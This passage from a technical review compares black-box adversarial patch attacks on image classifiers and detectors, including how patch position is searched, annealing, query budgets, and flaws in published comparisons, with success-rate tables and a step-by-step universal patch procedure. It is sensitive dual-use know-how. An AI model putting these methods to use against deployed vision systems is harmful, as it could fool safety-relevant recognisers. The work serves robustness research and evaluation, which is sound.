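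Kimhi and colleagues also leave unclear how much of the grid they tested. The full sweep would take about 15 billion placements, excluding squares that stick out of the picture, but they report totals of between 100 and 150 million forward passes. The numbers would agree if each pass handled a batch of about 130 pictures. But they also describe the released data as roughly 100 million predictions, which is less than 1% of the placements. The best-position rates are too low if they skipped positions, or are based on far fewer than 50,000 pictures if they skipped pictures.

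### Finding a good place without queries

The "Over the object" column comes from a shortcut that uses no queries. Kimhi and colleagues run a separate network, DeepLab-v3+, which estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object instead of the background. They add up these probabilities under the square and choose the position with the highest total.

They tried this on four ordinary networks and one adversarially trained network. With the large Plate patch, it beat random placement by 6 to 7 percentage points on the ordinary networks (they claim an average of 8) and by 3 on the adversarially trained one. On ResNet-50, the best position beat a random one by 45 points, and this method gained only 7 of those. Covering the object helps, but much of the object is no better than other places. In Kimhi and colleagues' own maps, most of the strongest positions lie on the object, but large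 parts of it have a weaker effect.

If a good position on one model is also good on another, an attacker could find it on a surrogate without querying the target. Kimhi and colleagues define a way to measure this, by retesting one model's positions on a second model, but they give no results. The shortcut provides indirect evidence, because it chooses the same position for all five networks and beats random placement on each. The networks therefore seem to share a weakness to patches on the object, but whether they also share their best positions remains untested.

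### Dividing the queries between moves and colours

Patch-RS does worse when it spends most of its queries on moving the square, even though the best positions may be much better than random ones. Croce and colleagues tested this with an untargeted 20 by 20 patch and 10,000 queries. They varied the number of moves per colour change and ran each version with five seeds.

| Moves : colour changes | Colour proposals | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet | Median queries, VGG | Median queries, ResNet |
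|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 1,000 | 76.8% ± 0.8 | 72.0% ± 0.8 | 779 | 731 |
| 4 : 1 | 2,000 | 82.4% ± 0.8 | 75.3% ± 0.5 | 485 | 443 |
| 1 : 1 | 5,000 | 86.8% ± 0.8 | 79.6% ± 1.1 | 352 | 316 |
| 1 : 4 | 8,000 | 87.8% ± 0.7 | 79.5% ± 1.4 | 429 | 438 |
| 1 : 9 | 9,000 | 87.5% ± 1.6 | 78.4% ± 0.6 | 542 | 533 |

The attack does 11 points worse on VGG and 7.5 points worse on ResNet when it uses 90% of its queries for moves instead of the 1 : 4 ratio that Patch-RS uses. One reason is that it doesn't finish optimising the colours. In the last 4,000 queries, it makes only about 400 colour proposals, though there are 1,200 possible single-channel flips.

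Between 1 : 1 and 1 : 9, the success rate hardly changes, and the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. The median number of queries does change. On VGG, the attack succeeds on half of the pictures within 352 queries at 1 : 1, compared with 429 at 1 : 4, and the gap on ResNet is wider. Frequent moves seem to help with the easier pictures, which take few queries, but have no clear benefit on the harder ones. An attacker could start at 1 : 1 and make moves rarer later, though Croce and colleagues only tested fixed ratios.

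They found the same ranking of attacks at every ratio, with Patch-RS ahead of the versions that use SignHunter or Square Attack for the colours. They also describe Patch-RS as less affected by a poor ratio, which is true of its median queries but not always of its success rate. On VGG, going from 1 : 4 to 9 : 1 lowered the success rate by 11 points for Patch-RS but by only 7.7 for the SignHunter version.

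CamoPatch reports a similar result with a 40 by 40 patch. The attack on VGG-16 failed on 12.9% of pictures when Williams and Li made one colour change per move, and on 9.6% when they made four.

None of these tests includes a patch that stays where it started, so they don't measure how much moving the patch helps. They show only that about 1,000 moves work nearly as well as 2,000 or 5,000. PatchMap doesn't measure this either, because its colours don't adapt. A badly placed patch might make up for much of its disadvantage if the attacker used all 10,000 queries on colours.

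### Why a position can't be judged alone

The loss depends on both the patch's position and its current colours. Suppose an attacker compares two positions in a picture of a dog under an open sky. The margin losses below are invented.

| Colours | Square in the sky | Square on the dog's head |
|---|---|---|
| First mosaic | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Patch after 3,000 queries | 0.5 | −0.2 |

With the first mosaic, the loss is lower in the sky than on the dog's head, so a greedy search that starts in the sky rejects a move to the head. After 3,000 queries, the same move would make the attack succeed because the patch has changed.

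Patch-RS can propose the same position again, but probably won't. It makes about 2,000 moves in 10,000 queries, so it can try less than 5% of the 42,025 positions, and its moves get shorter over time. It is more likely to try a position near the dog's head than the exact earlier one. How close it needs to be depends on how precisely the colours have to match their surroundings.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, studied how a patch's pattern depends on its position in face recognition, using 1,000 face images. They made patches at fixed positions with a white-box method, then pasted each pattern at every permitted position. The patterns tended to resemble the part of the face they were made on, so a patch beside an eye looked like a differently shaped eye. The positions that worked were mostly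 near the original one, and the model's confidence in the wrong identity fell gradually with distance. These patches tolerated larger shifts than the ones Karmon and colleagues tested on ImageNet, which failed when moved by one pixel, but each pattern still worked mostly within a small area.

Wei and colleagues criticise attacks that alternate between changing the patch's colours and moving it, such as the white-box attack by Rao and colleagues, because the search may never reach the best part of the picture.

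Their own attack avoids the problem by making new colours for each position it tries. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the position and a few settings for a white-box attack on surrogate models. The attacker runs that attack with the square in place, then sends the result to the target. At best, this succeeded on 96.65% of faces with an average of 11 queries. The attack needs surrogate face recognisers, which the score-based threat model of Croce and colleagues doesn't allow.

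### Accepting a worse position for a while

An attacker without surrogates can at least stop rejecting every position that looks worse. Simulated annealing, which CamoPatch uses for its moves, always accepts an improvement and accepts a worse position with probability

P = exp(−d / T), where T = t / k

Here d is the increase in the loss, k is the number of the current query, and T is the temperature. Williams and Li set t to 300. T falls in proportion to 1/k. They call this decrease exponential, but an exponential decrease would be much faster in the long run.

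In the dog example, moving the mosaic from the sky to the dog's head raises the loss by 0.4. At query 1,000, the temperature is 300/1,000 = 0.3, so the attacker accepts the move with probability exp(−0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.26. The next table compares this move with a much worse one at different points in the attack.

| Query | Temperature | Loss rises by 0.4 | Loss rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 88% | 51% |
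| 300 | 1 | 67% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.1% | practically 0 |

For the first few hundred queries, the square can move almost freely. The colours are crudest then, and comparing two positions is least informative, so annealing in effect postpones the choice of position. How long it does so depends on the scale of the scores. If the model returns probabilities, the margin loss can't exceed 1, and a move that leaves the prediction correct can't raise it by more than 1. The attacker would then accept any such move at least 37% of the time until query 300.

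CamoPatch draws each new position uniformly from the whole picture, whereas Patch-RS shortens its moves over time. With a 40 by 40 patch, only about one draw in 1,400 lands within two pixels of the current position, so CamoPatch can hardly fine-tune a good position and relies on colour changes late in the run.

The rule as Williams and Li describe it could also make the attacker give up a patch that works. If the old and new positions both fool the model, the attacker keeps the less visible patch, as with colour changes. Otherwise, the attacker uses the annealing rule, even when only the old position fools the model. Suppose the margin loss at query 9,000 is −0.02 and a move would raise it to 0.01. The temperature is 0.033, so the attacker would accept the move about 41% of the time and lose the working patch. Keeping a copy of the best working patch would prevent this.

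Williams and Li ran CamoPatch with and without annealing, leaving everything else the same.

| Network | With annealing | Without annealing |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2, adversarially trained | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 94.0% | 90.0% |

Annealing makes no real difference on the two ordinary networks, but it raises the success rate on the adversarially trained ones by four points, or about 40 of the 1,000 pictures. The results varied very little over ten runs. A separate test on VGG-16 fits the first finding. With t at 100 instead of 300, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of pictures, slightly less than with no annealing, so differences of about a point there are probably noise.

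It isn't clear why annealing makes a difference only on the adversarially trained networks. Greedy search might get stuck more often on difficult models, but without annealing, CamoPatch succeeds as often on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as on the ordinary one. Annealing also made the successful patches more visible on the WideResNet. Williams and Li attribute this to the extra pictures that annealing lets the attack succeed on, which need larger changes. Patch-RS might benefit less from annealing than CamoPatch, since it already has its own way of moving from wide exploration to small steps.

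### Learning where to look, or deciding once

Annealing still proposes positions at random. Two newer attacks use more information to choose a position, but neither works in the setting of the Patch-RS experiments. PatchBandit, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026), uses the results of earlier queries. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) uses the model's gradients to place a patch meant to go unnoticed by people.

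| | PatchBandit | IAP |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | stop a detector from reporting an object | make a classifier name a chosen class |
| Access | confidence scores | weights and gradients |
| Largest patch | 160 pixels wide, about 15% of the picture | 84 pixels wide, 14% |
| Position | chosen again in every round | chosen once, before the colours |

PatchBandit treats the choice of position as a bandit problem, in which a player has to balance options that have paid well against options that might pay better. It divides the picture into cells and describes each with four numbers, which cover how the cell lies relative to the nearest object, how much texture it has and whether it touches the border. Writing φ for these numbers, it assumes that the reward, the drop in the detector's confidence, is

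r = ⟨w, φ⟩ + noise

with unknown weights w. The attack keeps a probability distribution over w. In each round, it draws one set of weights from the distribution and chooses the cell with the highest predicted reward, a method called Thompson sampling. While the distribution is wide, the draws differ and the patch visits many kinds of cell. As results come in, the distribution narrows and the choices settle. In the chosen cell, the attack tests noisy copies of the patch, updates the colours with NES, and feeds the best reward back into the distribution. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

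It hid the original top class in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS. The description of the cells seems to contribute little, since a version without it reached 78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3%. The description may save queries on Faster R-CNN, where the median was 177 with it and 353 without, but on the other two detectors the version without it needed slightly fewer. The description also relies on the true object boxes, which an attacker would have to replace with the detector's predicted boxes.

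Changing colours are also a problem for the bandit, because a reward from an early round reflects a crude patch yet counts as much as a recent one when the attack updates its estimates. But the attack tries the same patch in many cells while developing its colours, which might make the patch less dependent on any one position.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report a median of 49 queries on YOLOv5 in one place and 1,079 in another. The 49 is probably the number of rounds. Each round takes 22 queries, plus one query at the start, so 49 rounds take exactly 1,079 queries. By the same calculation, the 8 reported for Faster R-CNN would be 177 queries.

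IAP scores every possible position of the square before it changes any colours. For each pixel under the square, it divides the pixel's importance to the true class, taken from a Grad-CAM map, by how easily a person would notice a change there, then adds up the results. Changes are harder to notice in textured areas, so the score is highest where the image is both textured and important to the true class. IAP then fixes the position and adjusts the colours over up to 1,000 gradient steps. With "toaster" as the target class, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of ImageNet pictures on all four networks tested.

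Dutta and Zhang also built a black-box version that takes the Grad-CAM map from a surrogate and improves the colours with NES. With 12,000 queries, it caused a wrong answer on 89% to 97% of pictures, depending on the network. These patches have nearly 18 times the area of a 20 by 20 square. A patch that large may succeed from many positions, so the result is weak evidence that choosing the position once, early in the attack, would be enough for a small patch.

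## Which black-box attack succeeds most often, and are the comparisons fair?

Among black-box attacks limited to one square, Patch-RS and CamoPatch have the best results on ordinary, undefended classifiers. In two comparisons, from 2022 and 2023, Patch-RS beat LOAP with GE, the version of LOAP that estimates gradients from queries, by about 25 to 39 percentage points in untargeted attacks. Newer attacks from 2025 and 2026 beat Patch-RS, but they don't keep to a square. The comparisons have several flaws, which cast more doubt on the smaller margins than on the large gap between Patch-RS and LOAP with GE.

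### The main experiment

Croce and colleagues (2022) attacked 500 ImageNet pictures on two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN (a VGG network that rescales the signals between its layers). Untargeted attacks were allowed a 20 by 20 patch and 10,000 queries. Targeted attacks were allowed a 40 by 40 patch and 50,000 queries, with a random target class for each picture. The number after ± is the standard deviation over five random seeds.

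Untargeted attacks, 20 by 20 patch, 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success, VGG | Success, ResNet | Mean queries, VGG | Mean queries, ResNet | Median, VGG | Median, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 87.8% ± 0.7 | 79.5% ± 1.4 | 2,160 | 2,808 | 429 | 438 |
| Sparse-RS + Square Attack | 85.6% ± 1.1 | 78.5% ± 1.0 | 2,367 | 2,877 | 533 | 458 |
| Sparse-RS + SignHunter | 82.6% | 75.3% | 2,479 | 3,290 | 514 | 549 |
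| LOAP with GE | 55.1% ± 0.6 | 40.6% ± 0.1 | 5,879 | 6,870 | 7,230 | 10,000 |
| TPA | 46.1% ± 1.1 | 49.0% ± 1.2 | 6,085 | 5,722 | 8,080 | 5,280 |
| White-box LOAP | 98.3% | 82.2% | – | – | – | – |

Targeted attacks, 40 by 40 patch, 50,000 queries:

| Attack | Success, VGG | Success, ResNet | Mean queries, VGG | Mean queries, ResNet | Median, VGG | Median, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 72.7% ± 0.9 | 55.6% ± 1.5 | 22,912 | 30,290 | 14,407 | 34,775 |
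| Sparse-RS + Square Attack | 70.9% ± 1.2 | 53.7% ± 0.9 | 23,749 | 32,290 | 15,569 | 40,122 |
| Sparse-RS + SignHunter | 63.6% | 48.6% | 25,634 | 31,250 | 19,026 | 50,000 |
| LOAP with GE | 23.9% ± 0.9 | 18.4% ± 0.9 | 44,134 | 45,370 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| TPA | 5.1% ± 1.2 | 6.0% ± 0.5 | 29,934 | 31,690 | 34,000 | 34,667 |
| White-box LOAP | 99.4% | 94.8% | – | – | – | – |

Patch-RS beats LOAP with GE by 33 and 39 percentage points in untargeted attacks and by 49 and 37 points in targeted ones. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the results vary by only about a point between seeds, and a success rate of 87.8% would typically shift by about 1.5 points with a different set of 500 images.

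The three attacks that use the Sparse-RS position search differ much less from one another. In targeted attacks, Patch-RS beats the Square Attack version by 1.8 and 1.9 points, or about nine pictures in 500. An attacker would therefore gain much more by switching from LOAP with GE to any of the three than by choosing the best of them.

### What the query counts mean

Croce and colleagues compute the mean and median over all pictures, including those where the attack failed. A failed attack normally counts as using the full budget. The invented example below, with five pictures and a budget of 10,000, shows why this matters.

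| Attack | Queries on each picture | Mean, all | Median, all | Mean, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 300, 900, failed, failed | 4,260 | 900 | 433 |
| B | 100, 300, failed, failed, failed | 6,080 | 10,000 | 200 |

Attack A matches attack B on the first two pictures and also succeeds on a third, where B fails. If the average covers only successes, B looks twice as fast because its average leaves out the third picture, which took A the longest.

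This also happens in the real data. When failures are excluded from the mean query counts for untargeted attacks on VGG, the SignHunter version averages about 895 queries per success and Patch-RS about 1,070. SignHunter appears faster only because Patch-RS also succeeds on some harder pictures.

The median over all pictures is the number of queries by which the attack has succeeded on half of them. On VGG, it is 429 for Patch-RS and 7,230 for LOAP with GE, about 17 times as many. A median equal to the query budget means that the attack failed on at least half of the pictures. LOAP with GE failed on 59.4% of pictures for ResNet, so its median there is the full budget of 10,000. Its targeted attacks failed on 76% of pictures for VGG and 82% for ResNet, but both medians are 50,000, the targeted budget, because the median stays at the budget once more than half of the attacks fail.

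The mean query count largely reflects the failure rate because each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries. Patch-RS failed on 12.2% of pictures on VGG, and those failures contribute 1,220 of its mean of 2,160 queries. On ResNet, failures contribute 2,050 of 2,808. A larger budget would therefore raise the mean even if the attack were just as fast on the pictures where it succeeds, so means from experiments with different budgets aren't comparable.

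TPA's query counts follow a different rule because it can stop a failing attack before the query budget runs out. Only 5.1% of its targeted attacks on VGG succeeded, yet half of these targeted attacks had ended by 34,000 queries. Most of those were failures that left at least 16,000 queries unused. As a result, TPA's mean query count is lower than that of LOAP with GE, even though TPA succeeded about a fifth as often.

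The targeted TPA results on ResNet also seem to come from three runs instead of the five that the paper describes. TPA uses its targeted budget in batches of 1,000, and the reported median is 34,667 ± 577. Medians of 34,000, 35,000 and 35,000 would give exactly those numbers, but five medians in whole or half thousands could not average 34,667. The success rate is so low that two more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

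### How much do estimated gradients cost LOAP?

Replacing exact gradients with estimates appears to lower LOAP's success rate by 43 points on VGG and 42 on ResNet in untargeted attacks, and by about 76 points on both in targeted ones. But the black-box version also uses smaller colour steps and tries one random shift per step instead of four, so the estimates may not account for the whole drop.

Neither change is likely to explain much of the loss. Rao and colleagues found that testing one shift instead of four made little difference, though they used much smaller images. Croce and colleagues chose the smaller step size while tuning the black-box attack for the highest success rate, so the original step size would probably have done worse. The number of steps can't explain the targeted loss either, because the black-box attack took several times as many steps as the white-box one.

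Their experiments with frames allow a cleaner comparison, because a frame has a fixed position. The untargeted black-box and white-box attacks on a frame both get 1,000 steps, and they differ only in the gradient and the step size.

| Attack on a frame | Untargeted, VGG | Untargeted, ResNet | Targeted, VGG | Targeted, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, exact gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
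| PGD, estimated gradients | 57.6% | 70.6% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| SignHunter | 79.9% | 88.7% | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Random search for frames | 90.2% | 94.0% | 65.7% | 88.0% |

Using estimated gradients lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks by 42 points on VGG and 29 on ResNet, and lowered that of targeted attacks by more. Poor gradient estimates alone can therefore cause a drop about as large as LOAP's. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a frame has several times as many colour values as a 20 by 20 patch, which makes its gradient harder to estimate. Running white-box LOAP with the smaller steps and one random shift would measure the drop directly, but Croce and colleagues don't report such a test.

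The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of choosing colours from the effect of searching for a position. The three best black-box attacks can move the square across most of the picture in one proposal, while LOAP with GE moves it five pixels at a time. With patches, the SignHunter version beats LOAP with GE by 27.5 points on VGG and 34.7 on ResNet. With frames, where neither attack has to find a position, SignHunter leads by 22.3 and 18.1. So on ResNet, a sizeable part of the gap might come from LOAP's slower position search.

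One reason to doubt this is that white-box LOAP also moves five pixels at a time and still has the highest success rate. Perhaps short moves are enough when the colours improve quickly. An attacker could combine estimated gradients with the Sparse-RS position search, but Croce and colleagues don't report a test of this.

### How close is Patch-RS to the white-box attack?

In untargeted attacks on ResNet, Patch-RS is only 2.7 points behind white-box LOAP. But LOAP's result isn't an upper limit, because it may miss some working patches even with exact gradients. When Croce and colleagues let attackers change 50 scattered pixels, random search without gradients did better than a white-box PGD attack. It left VGG wrong on 98.2% of pictures and ResNet on 95.8%, compared with 87.0% and 81.2% for PGD, counting pictures the models got wrong before the attack.

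For targeted attacks, white-box LOAP's success rate is 27 points higher than Patch-RS's on VGG and 39 points higher on ResNet. So for at least 39% of all test pictures on ResNet, LOAP found a working patch and Patch-RS failed to find one in 50,000 queries. Black-box searches have the most room to improve here.

### The CamoPatch comparison

Williams and Li (2023) compared CamoPatch with five other attacks, using untargeted 40 by 40 patches and 10,000 queries. They ran every attack ten times on 1,000 pictures per network. Besides familiar attacks, they included OPA (Fawzi and Frossard's rectangle attack) and Adv-Watermark, which uses watermarks to disturb the picture.

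The reported numbers are the network's accuracy after each attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The last three columns show the success rate, which is 100% minus that accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy left, VGG-16 | Accuracy left, ResNet-50 | Accuracy left, ViT-B/16 | Success, VGG-16 | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoPatch | 9.7% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
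| Patch-RS | 6.8% | 15.9% | 19.0% | 93.2% | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Adv-Watermark | 32.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| OPA | 32.2% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 66.9% |
| LOAP with GE | 38.0% | 48.0% | 43.9% | 62.0% | 52.0% | 56.1% |
| TPA | 47.1% | 39.0% | 38.1% | 52.9% | 61.0% | 61.9% |

The original table also gives VGG-16's accuracy before the attack, 73.36%, but subtracting 6.8% from it would be a mistake. For one defended network, the table gives an accuracy of 55.1% before any attack and 72.8% after LOAP with GE, which would mean that the attack improved the network.

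The two numbers appear to come from different sets of pictures. Williams and Li attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so its accuracy on them started at 100%. The "before" figure is presumably its accuracy on a general test set, including pictures it gets wrong. Another table in the paper supports this. It lists CamoPatch success rates of 90.3% on VGG-16 and 90.0% on ResNet-50, which match 100% minus the accuracy after the attack. The success rate of Patch-RS on VGG-16 is therefore 93.2%, not 66.5%.

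Patch-RS again beats LOAP with GE, by 31 points on VGG-16, 32 on ResNet-50 and 25 on ViT-B/16. This helps confirm the earlier result because a different research group ran the experiment, using a larger patch and different settings for estimating the gradient. Of the two weaker attacks, LOAP with GE beats TPA on VGG and trails it on ResNet, as in the 2022 experiment.

CamoPatch beats Patch-RS by 6 points on ResNet-50 and 11 on ViT-B/16, but loses by about 3 on VGG-16. Williams and Li describe the VGG-16 difference as not statistically significant, which seems inconsistent with their own figures. They report variances of 0.03 and 0.04 over ten runs, so the difference is more than ten standard deviations if the unit is squared percentage points. These variances may be unreliable, because a second table gives 1.0 for the same attack with the same settings. But even with a variance of 1.0, a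 3-point difference over ten runs would probably be real.

This comparison can't show which attack is fastest, because every attack ran until it had used all of its queries.

### Who tuned the attacks?

An attack usually does better when its settings are tuned for the test, and Croce and colleagues did tune LOAP with GE for the highest final success rate. But they didn't use the tiles from *Prior Convictions* to estimate gradients, and doing so might have closed part of the gap.

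Patch-RS may also have had a slight advantage, because Croce and colleagues apparently chose its ratio of moves to colour changes on the same pictures they used to report the final result. When they compared several ratios, their results for the chosen one were identical to those in the main experiment. Similar ratios gave almost the same success rates, so the reuse can't have mattered much.

Williams and Li chose CamoPatch's settings by testing a grid of 16 combinations on VGG-16 with 1,000 correctly classified pictures. They ran the other attacks with recommended settings. For LOAP with GE, they used far narrower noise than Croce and colleagues chose after tuning it for patches.

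OPA's results suggest that this version of LOAP may be weak. OPA doesn't optimise the colours of its rectangles, yet it beat LOAP with GE on all three networks, by 20 points on ResNet-50. OPA may instead have won because it covered more of the picture. If Williams and Li used OPA's usual settings, its rectangles may have covered more than the 3.2% that a 40 by 40 square covers.

The two versions of LOAP with GE use very different settings, so a single bad choice of settings is unlikely to explain why both did much worse than Patch-RS. But neither experiment shows how well the best possible gradient estimator would do.

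### Was the test fair to TPA?

Yang and colleagues report success rates above 99% for TPA in both targeted and untargeted attacks. Croce and colleagues measured success rates of 5.1% and 6.0% in targeted attacks. Both results can be correct, because Croce and colleagues allowed TPA only one square instead of several.

The one-square limit is fair in that every attack in the experiment had to follow it. But it prevents TPA from using extra patches on difficult pictures, so the low success rate doesn't show that TPA is a poor attack when several patches are allowed.

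The settings were less even. Croce and colleagues got the best untargeted settings from TPA's inventors. For targeted attacks, they started from settings in the released code, doubled the batch size to fit the larger budget, and describe no further tuning. TPA also left many of its targeted queries unused. Restarting it with those queries might have produced a few more successes, but TPA would have needed about nine times as many successes as it had to match Patch-RS on ResNet.

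Croce and colleagues left out Fawzi and Frossard's rectangle attack because TPA had already outperformed it. That is a weak reason to exclude it under this threat model, because in untargeted attacks TPA covered less of the picture but did not succeed more often. In the CamoPatch comparison, OPA beat TPA by 15 points on VGG-16, 11 on ResNet-50 and 5 on ViT-B/16, although OPA may have covered a larger area there.

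Mahmood and Rathbun complain that papers introducing new attacks often don't compare them with the strongest existing ones, and argue that success rates are only comparable when the threat models match. Caution is also needed because all of these comparisons come from researchers who were introducing their own attack. An attack's results in other people's papers are therefore more informative. By this standard, there is good evidence that Patch-RS succeeds more often than TPA and LOAP with GE, since Williams and Li had no obvious reason to favour it.

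### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons test Patch-RS against attacks that have more freedom over the patch's shape. In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) optimise the shape, number, position and colours of irregular patches together, and report that this clearly outperforms several earlier attacks. Gupta and colleagues (2026) reprint that paper's results for IMPACT, Patch-RS and TPA alongside those for their own thin-stroke attack, STROKE. The table shows success rates for attacks limited to a nominal 2% of the picture and 10,000 queries.

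| Attack | Untargeted, VGG-16 | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Untargeted, ViT-B/16 | Targeted, VGG-16 | Targeted, ResNet-50 | Targeted, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE (2026) | 100% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 80.0% | 43.0% | 70.8% |
| IMPACT (2025) | 95.2% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 35.4% | 57.8% | 48.2% |
| Patch-RS (run in 2025) | 94.4% | 93.6% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| TPA (run in 2025) | 59.8% | 57.0% | 55.2% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 13.6% |

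Patch-RS's success rate is only 3 to 6 points below the best attack's in the untargeted setting, but 38 to 53 points below it in the targeted setting. The newer attacks can spread their pixels over several places, so these results don't show that they would be better than Patch-RS at searching for a single square.

The query budget also matters for targeted attacks. On VGG-16, doubling it from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised Patch-RS's success rate from 15.6% to 30.8%, so many of its attacks were probably still making progress when the queries ran out. In the 2022 experiment, Patch-RS needed 14,407 queries to succeed on half of the pictures for VGG, even with a larger patch. The attacks might therefore rank differently at 50,000 queries than at 10,000.

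Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the reprinted results don't come from fully matched tests, so they reran three untargeted attacks against ResNet-50 on the same images and hardware.

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The new success rates for IMPACT and Patch-RS are within about a percentage point of the reprinted ones, which makes the 2025 figures more credible. In the same test, IMPACT needed about half as many queries as Patch-RS but took 29 times as long per picture. Someone testing their own model might therefore prefer Patch-RS, while an attacker who pays for each query might accept IMPACT's extra computing.

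Gupta and colleagues also report results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes, for a patch covering 5% of the image and 5,000 queries. Patch-RS succeeded on about 98% of untargeted attacks on both. In targeted attacks, it reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 82.5% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is higher than STROKE's 80.8%, so the newer attack doesn't always succeed more often.

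Gupta and colleagues don't include LOAP with GE in any of these tests, so the 2023 comparison is still the more recent of the two tests described here that directly compare Patch-RS with estimated gradients.

### One attack, four papers

Patch-RS appears in all four papers, so its results give a rough check on whether the papers' numbers are comparable. The table shows the untargeted success rate of Patch-RS on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries.

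| Who ran Patch-RS | Share of the picture | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025 | 1% | 88.2% |
| Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025 | 2% | 93.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 2% | 92.4% |
| Williams and Li, 2023 | 3.2% | 84.1% |

The largest patch did worse than those covering 1% and 2%, although a larger patch should make the attack easier. The same thing happened on ViT-B/16, where Patch-RS succeeded on 91.8% of pictures with 2% of the area in a 2025 paper and on 81.0% with 3.2% in a 2023 paper. The papers may have used different pictures, different trained versions of the same network, or different settings for Patch-RS. Whatever the cause, a ten-point difference between two papers may have little to do with the attacks themselves.

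CamoPatch's lead of 6 to 11 points over Patch-RS is about as large as the unexplained differences between papers, which weakens the case for preferring it. The lead would still count if the 2023 tests used harder images or networks, since both attacks faced them, but it might disappear if Patch-RS had poor settings for a 40 by 40 patch. The gap of at least 25 points between Patch-RS and LOAP with GE is more convincing because it is larger than these differences and appears within each paper.

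### Old networks

The networks in these comparisons are old. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 date from the mid-2010s, and ViT-B/16, the newest undefended network used to compare Patch-RS against LOAP with GE, dates from 2020. The gap between the two attacks was smallest on ViT-B/16, at 25 points. One transformer can't establish a trend, but this result is some reason not to assume that the gap of nearly 40 points on ResNet would carry over to newer models.

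Gupta and colleagues found that STROKE nearly always succeeded against several newer networks, including ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. They don't report Patch-RS results for those networks. Small patches of some shape can therefore still fool newer classifiers, but these tests don't show how often a single square would, or which black-box search would be best at finding one.

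## Can one patch fool a black-box model on many images?

An attacker can use queries alone to make one patch that fools a model on many images, but its success depends heavily on the network and the target class. In tests by Croce and colleagues, the best universal patches made VGG predict the attacker's target class about 70% of the time and ResNet about 30% of the time. These patches measured 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the picture.

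Unlike an image-specific patch, a universal one can't rely on a weak spot in one picture or on colours fitted to its surroundings. Croce and colleagues also make the attack targeted, so the same patch, wherever it is placed, has to make the model classify pictures of a banana, a church and a dog all as, say, a digital clock.

### One loss for many pictures

To search for a universal patch, the attacker needs a loss that covers many pictures at once. Croce and colleagues paste the patch into 30 pictures at random positions and add up the cross-entropy losses for the target class t:

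L_univ(δ) = Σ L_CE(f(x̃ᵢ), t), for i = 1 to 30

where x̃ᵢ is picture i with the patch δ pasted in. Apart from its sign, this is a small-sample version of the average that Brown and colleagues maximise, without their rotations and changes of size.

Suppose the attacker uses three pictures instead of 30 and recolours part of the patch. The probabilities below are invented.

| Picture | Target's probability before | After | Loss before | Loss after |
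|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 60% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Bowl | 50% | 45% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 1% | 3% | 4.61 | 3.51 |
| Total | | | 5.81 | 5.00 |

The change makes the patch worse on two of the three pictures, but the attacker keeps it because the total falls. The logarithm gives the most weight to pictures on which the patch fails badly. That helps if the patch is supposed to work on every picture, but the search may also make the patch worse on pictures where it nearly works to improve it on pictures where it has no chance of working.

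### Making the patch on another model

To test whether a surrogate could replace queries, Croce and colleagues made white-box patches on VGG and tried them on ResNet, and vice versa. They trained each patch for 1,000 steps on 200 images, with new random positions at every step. They used both PGD and MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM also uses gradients from earlier steps, and it had transferred better than PGD in attacks that make small changes to a whole image.

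| Patch made on | Tested on | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG, new pictures | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| VGG | ResNet | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet | ResNet, new pictures | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| ResNet | VGG | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The patches almost always work on new pictures as long as the network stays the same. So a 50 by 50 square is large enough for a universal patch on either network, and the difficulty is getting the patch to work on a network it wasn't made for. The VGG19 patches of Yang and colleagues also failed to transfer.

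### Making the patch by querying the target

The alternative is to run Sparse-RS on the target itself, which works as follows.

1. Draw 30 pictures and a random position in each.
2. Start from a mosaic of coloured squares, as in Patch-RS.
3. Recolour a small square inside the patch, paste the new version into all 30 pictures, and query the model on each of them.
4. Keep the change if the total loss falls.
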